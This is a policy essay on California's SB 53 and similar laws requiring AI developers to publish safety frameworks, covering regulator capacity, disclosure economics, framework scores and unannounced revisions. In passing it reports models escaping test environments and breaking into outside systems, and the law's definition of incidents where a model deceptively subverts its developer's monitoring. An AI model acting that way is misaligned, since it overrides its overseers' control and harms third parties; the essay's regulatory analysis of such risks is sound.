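# Does Mandatory AI Safety Disclosure Work When Regulators Cannot Evaluate What Is Disclosed?

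## What AI disclosure laws require and who can check it

AI safety disclosure laws require the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a government agency. California passed the first such law in the United States, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Under SB 53, the developer writes the safety document, decides which tests are good enough, and can release the model without anyone's permission, whereas a drug maker needs a licence. Lawmakers are relying heavily on disclosure itself to reduce the risks.

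The agency that receives safety documents may be unable to tell a good one from a bad one. In California the reports go to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which ordinarily handles disaster response, grants and the 9-1-1 telephone network. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the office's new AI duties, according to the state Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES as a whole would have 1,914 positions. The AI money is for setting up ways to receive the reports, and the agenda's description does not mention assessing them.

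Even two positions provide some expertise. The reporting portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* is housed in the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is a sensible place to send reports about hacking. The state Justice Department, which enforces the law, would get eight positions and $2.2 million. This is still a very small staff for overseeing companies that each take in more than $500 million a year.

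### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines fall on large developers.

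A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that gives one patient fatal medical advice.

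Every large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters:

- national and international standards and industry best practice
- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them
- the review of those safeguards before release or extensive internal use
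- the use of outside assessors
- updates to the framework
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- the response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the developer's own use of its models

The Act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" using outside assessors, but does not oblige it to hire any. An analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

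Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at or before the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A company could provide all of this without having run any safety tests. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card, the technical document they commonly release with a model, if it contains the same information.

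Other disclosures never reach the public. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries, like incident reports, are exempt from California's public records law. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

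Critical safety incidents come in four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

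A frontier developer must report such an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already happened. This restriction became awkward in 2026, when AI models began breaking into other companies' systems.

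Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers file, and from January 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with the names removed. Developers post their safety frameworks online instead of submitting them to Cal OES, and SB 53 does not require any official to read them.

The Act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer that breaks this rule, or fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue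 for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the Act, but it sets no fines for breaching them.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. Legislators responded to opponents by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and making internal-use assessments confidential, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by creating a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California had therefore already rejected a design with an expert reviewer, so the lack of one in SB 53 was deliberate.

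New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) has the same basic structure as California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. It sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates a dedicated oversight office. Illinois's SB 315 also centres on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three overlap enough that OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* urges Congress to adopt their common core nationally, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. A regulated company's support for its own regulation may mean that the rules are workable, or that they do not demand very much.

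### The case for starting with disclosure

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of researchers to suggest something better. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on "trust but verify", and SB 53 grew out of the report.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest statement of the reasoning. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because detailed rules written now may entrench practices that turn out to be useless, but people may get hurt while policymakers wait for better evidence. Developers also hold much of the relevant expertise. The report therefore proposes letting developers design their own risk management, making them publish the evidence behind it, and using that evidence to write better rules later. John Bailey reaches a similar view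 in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a free-market think tank. He argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments.

This argument is good but incomplete. If a statute had required a particular safety test in 2025, that test might well have been worthless by 2027. A disclosure duty stays useful for longer because the developer has to describe its current practices.

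The text of SB 53 offers little support for the claim by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies say. It contains no power to inspect a developer's premises or records and no duty to hand over raw test results, and legislators removed the audits that would have supplied the verification. The Carnegie group does accept that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

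State officials have since moved in that direction. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on independent verification of frameworks and reports. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for state-set safety standards and mandatory independent oversight. These proposals are not yet law. The announcement ties their urgency to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and cites nothing that officials learned by reading a safety framework. It therefore does not show that disclosure is resolving the evidence dilemma by leading to firmer rules.

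### What it means to evaluate a disclosure

The complaint that a regulator "cannot evaluate" a disclosure conflates several abilities. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that crosses a stated threshold until certain safeguards are in place.

An existence check establishes whether the framework is on the company's website, whether it covers the ten required matters, and whether a transparency report came out with the new model. Anyone with a browser and a copy of the statute can do this. However, a company has these duties only if it used enough computing power, and outsiders usually cannot see how much it used. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions each year, to consider whether people other than the developer could verify who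 falls under them.

A compliance check determines whether a developer did what its framework said it would. For example, it can establish whether the developer ran the biological test before release, whether it tested the version it released, and whether the safeguards were switched on. Sometimes a checker can find a failure by comparing the framework with the transparency report and looking for promises that the report doesn't address. More often the answer is in the developer's internal records, and then access to those records matters more than scientific training.

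In a soundness check, a reviewer judges the quality of the safety argument. This includes whether a low test score shows that the model could not help a novice build a weapon, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out, and whether the threshold is in the right place. Only a specialist can answer these questions, and the specialist may need to work with the model itself.

SB 53 fines developers that lack a safety framework or fail to follow their own. It sets no standard for whether a framework is sound, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak one is within the law. Even if Cal OES hired specialists who could criticise such a framework in detail, SB 53 would give them no power to order a change. California is short of both expertise and authority, and fixing one shortage would not fix the other. The ban on misleading statements helps a little. If a developer claims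 that its safeguards are effective and they plainly are not, the Attorney General might have a case, but proving it would take the technical judgement that the state lacks.

### How disclosure could change what developers do

If the agency cannot judge the documents, the pressure on developers has to come from someone or something else. In SB 53, the legislature found that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", which suggests more than one mechanism. The table lists six possible mechanisms.

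| Route | How it would change conduct | What someone has to judge | Is an expert regulator necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency action | Officials demand corrections, seek fines or alert other authorities | Compliance, and soundness in serious cases | Yes, beyond missing or late documents |
| Buyers and investors | Customers and shareholders favour safer developers | Which developers are safer than others | No, but they need advisers or ratings they can trust |
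| Public pressure | Reporters, researchers and campaigners expose broken promises | Mostly compliance | No |
| Lawsuits over false statements | The prospect of liability makes companies careful about what they assert | Whether a statement was false | No, if lawyers can hire expert witnesses |
| Internal discipline | Writing a procedure down, and being bound by it, makes staff follow it | Compliance, by the company's own people | No |
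| Evidence for later laws | Legislators learn what developers do and write better rules | Whether the evidence is true and representative | Usually, at the point of writing the rules |

Agency action is the only one of these that clearly fails without expertise inside the agency. This is the best reason to think SB 53 could do some good with two people at Cal OES. Lawsuits require less in-house expertise because public lawyers can hire outside experts. The budget agenda from Senate Budget and Fiscal Review shows that the state Justice Department plans to use software consultants and expert witnesses in its cases against illegal online gambling. But someone has to suspect that a statement is false before lawyers can hire a witness to prove it.

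Disclosure laws can also discipline a developer internally, even if no outsider reads what it discloses, and this effect gets less attention than it deserves. Because a large developer must comply with its own framework, its lawyers have to worry about statements that used to be a public relations matter. SB 53 also requires an internal channel through which employees who work on these risks can report violations anonymously. Whoever reports gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors must see the reports at least every quarter, except where one of them is the person accused.

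The Act also creates a perverse incentive, however. The Attorney General can fine a developer for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to make fewer and vaguer promises. How far developers have followed that advice is an empirical question.

The other routes depend on outsiders who can tell good disclosures from bad ones. The case for disclosure needs some theory here, because it is not obvious that publishing a claim makes anyone believe it, or that it should.

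### Why it matters whether anyone can check

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models of a seller who knows the quality of a product and a buyer who does not. In both models, the seller reveals everything without any law requiring it if certain conditions hold, including that the buyer can check what the seller says.

In a simple example, three developers have safety practices that deserve scores of 90, 60 and 30. Each developer knows its own score. Customers know the three scores but not which developer has which, and they trust each developer according to their best guess of its score.

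If customers can check developers' claims, lying won't work, and each developer can only choose whether to publish. When three developers at 90, 60 and 30 points all stay silent, customers guess the average, 60, for each. The developer at 90 would gain 30 points by publishing, so it does. Customers now know that the silent developers are the 60 and the 30, and their guess for each falls to 45. The developer at 60 then publishes too, and customers can infer that the last one is at 30, so they rate all three correctly. Economists call this unravelling.

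Unravelling can stall even when claims can be checked. Suppose that publishing lowers each developer's payoff by 20 points, say because it gives away trade secrets. The developer at 90 still does better by publishing, which leaves it with 70. The developer at 60 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 40, while silence leaves it with 45 as long as customers group it with the worst developer. This is a respectable argument for making disclosure compulsory, since a mandate forces middling and weak developers to disclose when the market would let them stay silent.

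If customers cannot check the claims, each developer announces a score of 90, because a false claim carries no penalty and no customer can disprove it. Sensible customers ignore the announcements and go back to guessing 60 for everyone. The safest developer gets 30 points less than it deserves, and the least safe gets 30 more. A mandate does not help, because all three developers were already announcing scores without one.

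Disclosure that nobody can check is unfair, and it also means customers give a developer no reason to be safer. A developer that raises its practices from 30 to 60 gains 30 points of trust when its disclosures can be checked. When they can't, it gains none for the money it spent, because customers cannot see the improvement.

Real disclosures fall somewhere between these cases, in good part because they are vague. "Our score is at least 30" is true for all three developers. In Milgrom's analysis, the buyer assumes the worst that the words allow and treats a developer that says this as scoring 30, so developers with higher scores report them precisely. That works only if readers can recognise vagueness. A reader who cannot tell "we conduct rigorous evaluations" from a real description of a rigorous evaluation will not assume the worst, so boilerplate becomes a good strategy for the worst developer.

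Fines can partly substitute for checking. Considering fines alone, a company can expect to profit from a false claim whenever its gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a $1 million fine and a one-in-ten chance of detection, that threshold is $100,000. Even with certain detection, it is only $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the commercial value of releasing a leading model on time. Exposure could easily harm a developer more through lost trust than through penalties, but it also requires someone who can check the claim.

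In both economists' models, the checker need not be a regulator. It could be a customer, a rival or a university laboratory, provided that others believe what it reports. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test some claims in a safety framework by trying to get past the model's safeguards. Claims about internal use are the hardest for outsiders to check because they concern models that outsiders may never have access to. Under SB 53, the summaries of these claims go confidentially to Cal OES, so they most need an expert reader in government because nobody else will see them.

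### Three ways to fail, and what counts as working

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of disclosure law into three gaps. The paper covers training data rules such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of the datasets used to develop their systems. It does not cover safety frameworks, but its classification fits them fairly well too.

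A specification gap exists when the law requires the wrong information for its purpose. The basic transparency report under SB 53 is a fairly clear example, because a smaller frontier developer must list its model's languages and release date but need not mention catastrophic risk. An enforcement gap exists when nothing ensures that the required information is accurate. Shen and colleagues point out that this is partly a technical problem in their field. A model may have memorised a document without ever reproducing it, so even an expert who questions the finished model at length may be unable to tell what it was trained on. For safety frameworks, the more basic problem is that no official has to check them. An outcome gap (which Shen and colleagues call an "impact gap" in their abstract) exists when the information is available but developers don't change what they do.

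The gaps are independent, so hiring more technical staff would not close all of them. Expert staff could close much of an enforcement gap, but they would not fix a law that requires companies to disclose the wrong facts, and they might not change a company that can ignore the right ones without serious consequences.

A disclosure law works if developers behave more safely than they would have without it. For example, a developer might run a test it would have skipped, delay or restrict a release, repair a safeguard, or withdraw a false claim. Longer documents and a high filing rate do not count as success. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, so the existence of a framework in 2026 is weak evidence that the law achieved anything.

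Two less direct results deserve partial credit. If an outsider uses a disclosure to catch a broken promise, the information has reached someone who understood it, but the credit is small until the developer acts in response. If disclosures lead to a better law, that is a real benefit, provided the evidence came from them and not from an unrelated scandal. The account should also include changes for the worse that the law causes, such as a developer deleting a commitment from its framework to avoid being fined for breaking it.

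## What AI developers' published safety frameworks say

Publishing a safety framework helps outsiders catch a developer breaking its commitments only if those commitments are specific. Researchers who have read the frameworks line by line found hundreds of identifiable commitments, but the wording tends to become vaguer where a developer might have to hold back a model. They also found that developers often loosen their commitments without saying so clearly.

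### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety framework. The researchers, from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

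On each criterion, a company could score from 0% for not mentioning it to 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We will" earned more than "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the passage it disputes.

| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
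|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
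| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The median score is 18%, but the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, which nuclear operators have had decades to meet. It is fairer to compare the companies with each other. A framework that combined the best answer to each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Much of what the typical framework lacks therefore already appears in competitors' frameworks.

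The ranking deserves less weight. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on broader evidence, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. A policy can also score high without being good, because a company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model.

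A reader of these frameworks can often find out who will decide whether to release a model, but not what test result would make them refuse. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Amazon spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses. But every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it will accept. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

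### What a commitment lets a reader test

In its framework of December 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, promised to maintain "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure. Anyone with access to a Grok model could run the benchmark and compare the result with the promise. The standard is lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, but any reader can see this because xAI stated a number. In June 2026 the company replaced the number with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security". No test by an outsider could show that xAI had breached that statement.

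Google DeepMind made a similar change in the third version of its framework. It had previously said that a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough, "will be updated" as testers probed for weaknesses and the company revised its understanding of the threats. It changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary", so DeepMind could keep the commitment without ever updating a safety case again.

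A precisely worded commitment can still be hard for outsiders to check. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, once a new model was four times more advanced in "Effective Compute", or an existing model had received six months of improvements, the company had to check whether the model needed full testing. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% for this commitment. But effective compute is a company's own estimate of how much computing power and better methods have together added to a model. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal records to know when the fourfold mark had passed, so the commitment would be useful to an auditor or a whistleblower but much less useful to a reporter.

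According to Stelling and colleagues, vague commitments prevent outsiders from predicting what a company will do, judging whether its plans are adequate, or establishing afterwards whether it did what it promised. The third problem matters most for the fines under SB 53, because it is nearly impossible for a company to break a commitment that says only what it "may" do. But companies wrote most of these commitments before the fines existed, so the law did not cause the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues measured.

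### Changes that developers did not announce

Developers revise their frameworks, and a reader who sees only the current version cannot tell which commitments used to be stronger. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of this change a reader could discover from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or a blog post announcing the new version.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. The collection includes nine companion documents and 43 versions, counting files that developers replaced without a new version number. Seven developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced each commitment from the old text to the new one in twelve revisions, which produced 710 entries, including new commitments.

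A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a given result. Rewording of equal force did not count. Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision and sorted the changes into three classes:

- announced, if the account would tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction
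- partially announced, if the account named the commitment or its general class but not what had happened to it
- silent, if the account did not identify the change at all

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate of silent revision, which counts both silent and partially announced changes, is 252 out of 392, or 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118 out of 392, or 30%.

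| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved, as a share of existing commitments that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
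| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The other four revisions were all xAI's, and Zhu found no account of any of them.

Some of the unannounced changes were substantial. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever it could not comply with the matching safety procedures. In version 2.0, it committed instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this change. Google DeepMind removed a figure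 from one of its thresholds, changing AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to progress faster than "historical rates", and said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Meta and Anthropic were more candid. Meta's changelog records that its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, so Zhu left these out of the 64%. But Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, but did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

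Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The developers also added 173 new commitments, including 57 that Meta added in one revision. With these additions included, the weakened, removed and moved commitments make up about 48% of all material changes. These counts do not show whether the new commitments are worth more than what the developers gave up.

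Developers were also less forthcoming about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, at least on the strict measure. They failed to fully announce 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were about equally likely to leave out a weakening or a strengthening, but when they did mention a change, they were less likely to say plainly that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the staff who write changelogs may just emphasize the additions they are proudest of.

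SB 53 does not appear to have improved matters so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the Act took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Zhu makes no causal claim from so few revisions, and the two groups contain different companies. Among the developers in both groups, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% and DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The comparison also gives some evidence against the worry that the threat of fines would make developers gut their frameworks, since the share of changes that weakened existing commitments was 78% before the Act took effect and 72% afterwards.

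The study's coding is a serious weakness. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, coded the texts first, and Zhu then reviewed many of the decisions, including every disputed one. Other runs of Claude did all the reliability checks. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, and Anthropic wrote two of the eight framework revisions used to calculate the headline rates. On a sample of 50 entries, two other Claude models' agreement with the final codes on whether a change was announced scored only 0.59 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

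Most of the disagreement concerned the line between announced and partially announced changes. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the strict rate changed little, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so it depends far more on judgement. Developers' accounts do seem to leave out a great deal, but the exact percentages seem unreliable. Zhu also has no comparable figures for other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

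### Why a justification is not a list of changes

SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change, but they can explain why they made the change without stating what it was. Microsoft's changelog, for example, gives a reason in the line "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers have to compare the two versions of the framework to learn that Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one every twelve. A yearly review is the minimum under both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so Microsoft seems to have chosen its new schedule to match the legal minimum.

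Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document whose wording closely follows SB 53, contains a similar entry. In March 2026 the company revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". A reader cannot tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser. By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had also removed the earlier versions from its site, so nobody outside the company could compare the texts.

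The duty to justify changes may also go unmet. xAI revised its framework in June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. Zhu found no published explanation for the revision but does not allege a breach. The Act required an explanation only if its duties for large developers applied to xAI and the revision was a "material modification", a term the Act does not define.

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would technically satisfy the duty, but it leaves more of the work to the reader. The redline Zhu traced had 15 marked passages, six of them editorial, and Anthropic did not state whether two of the five material changes strengthened or weakened a commitment.

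There is a case for legally requiring developers to compare versions of their frameworks, even though anyone can do so with free software, because outsiders may not have both versions. Zhu took 14 files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three known versions. Developers had also replaced nine files without changing the version number. In one of these replacements, Meta narrowed its whole framework to cover models that exceed the current frontier but not models that only match it. Even when both texts are public, few people compare them, and investors routinely overlook changed wording in company filings that they could profit from noticing. Requiring developers to keep every past version online would be an inexpensive addition to Zhu's proposal.

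The proposal also suits a regulator without technical staff. Judging whether a threshold for biological risk is in the right place takes scientific training, but an official can confirm that a company has disclosed a change to the threshold by reading two documents carefully. The proposal would not stop developers from weakening their commitments, but they would have to admit it at the time, when reporters and legislators might still object.

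### How companies answered the training-data law

California's AB 2013 provides a second test of what companies write when officials don't review it. The law contains no enforcement provisions of its own. Shen and colleagues looked at companies' first responses to the law.

OpenAI posted a short document stating that it uses "a variety of data sources, including publicly available data", along with data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. This is boilerplate that almost any large AI developer could publish. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini. It acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law, including how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues judged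 that none of the three documents was specific enough to guarantee the protection of personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train their models.

Legislators had made this outcome more likely. Early in the bill's passage, they responded to industry objections by reducing the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". Later they allowed developers to give general ranges for the amount of data. A company can meet these requirements in a few paragraphs. The gap between Anthropic's answer and OpenAI's also suggests that how much a company revealed depended mainly on what it was willing to publish and little on the law.

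xAI sued in federal court to block AB 2013 instead of arguing about the level of detail. It argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing companies to give up trade secrets, and the First by compelling speech. It also complained that the law doesn't explain how consumers would use the information, so the real benefit would go to competitors. This is self-serving, but the complaint about consumers has some force, because a person choosing a chatbot can do very little with the number of data points in its training set.

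The safety frameworks are much more specific than these summaries, even though no official has to review either. The most likely reason is that companies have different incentives for each. A precise account of training data could help a copyright owner sue, while a precise safety framework may reassure customers and win goodwill. SB 53's fines for broken promises give companies some reason to make their frameworks less specific. If lawyers come to see frameworks mainly as a source of liability, the frameworks may become as vague as OpenAI's paragraph about its data.

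### Which models fall below the computing threshold

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations misses some leading models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Counting later fine-tuning would not bring these models above the threshold, because the figures already include the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from Anthropic.

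This does not allow Anthropic to stop publishing a safety framework. Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, regardless of the size of its other models. The word "most" leaves room for such a model, and a commenter on the LessWrong post thought the statement was consistent with Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, having exceeded the threshold. Anthropic also maintains a compliance document that follows the Act's wording, which suggests it considers itself covered.

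The Act requires transparency reports only for frontier models. Anthropic did not have to publish a report for any Claude model that stayed under 10^26 operations, even if that model was among the most capable on the market, though it could still publish a system card voluntarily. The gap is larger for a company that keeps all its models below that threshold. However dangerous its models became, the company would not be a frontier developer, so it would not be required to produce a framework, transparency reports or incident reports.

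A fixed threshold also covers less over time. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations today is just above the law's threshold of 10^26. A year later, a developer could build its equal with 4 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover it. After three years, the figure would be about 4 × 10^24, below even a threshold of 10^25. Under these assumptions, lowering the threshold tenfold would keep models of a given ability covered for about two more years.

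Anthropic has been asking for that lower figure since June 2026. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had accepted 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and he proposed 10^25 for large developers, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do, so the change might well bring more of its own models under the law than of theirs. This makes the proposal more credible than most regulated companies' requests for regulation.

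The episode also confirms that outsiders struggle to establish who has to disclose. AI companies generally keep their computing totals secret, and McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had overestimated its figures. An official relying on public estimates would have wrongly concluded that SB 53 covered some Claude models. McCandlish suggested that regulators also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Those criteria would fit the law's purpose better than a count of operations, but they would be harder to apply. A non-specialist can use a count once the company supplies it, while establishing a model's capabilities requires testing, which would increase the need for the expertise that California lacks.

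### The case that frameworks are informative

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the Act as vague or partial on most of ten principles and concludes that it provides only "disclosure of intentions", without verified compliance. That is a fair description of a framework, but intentions can still be worth publishing, because outsiders can notice when a developer weakens or breaks them, even without an expert regulator. Zhu counted commitments that had been weakened. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing the model and its test results, although the company had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

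Vague wording also has a reasonable defence. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models, and a rigid promise made in 2024 could force a developer to keep running a worthless test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to competitors that proceed with weaker safeguards. Several frameworks address this concern by measuring a model's risk against what rival models already make possible. But if one company lowers its standards, the others may then lower theirs without breaking a promise. Uncertainty is a better reason to revise a commitment openly than to write one that no evidence could show the company had broken.

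Stelling and colleagues suggest that the current frameworks may work better for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. This fits their finding that the companies explain their decision procedures much better than their limits. A procedure with a named decision-maker can change what staff do even if no outsider checks it.

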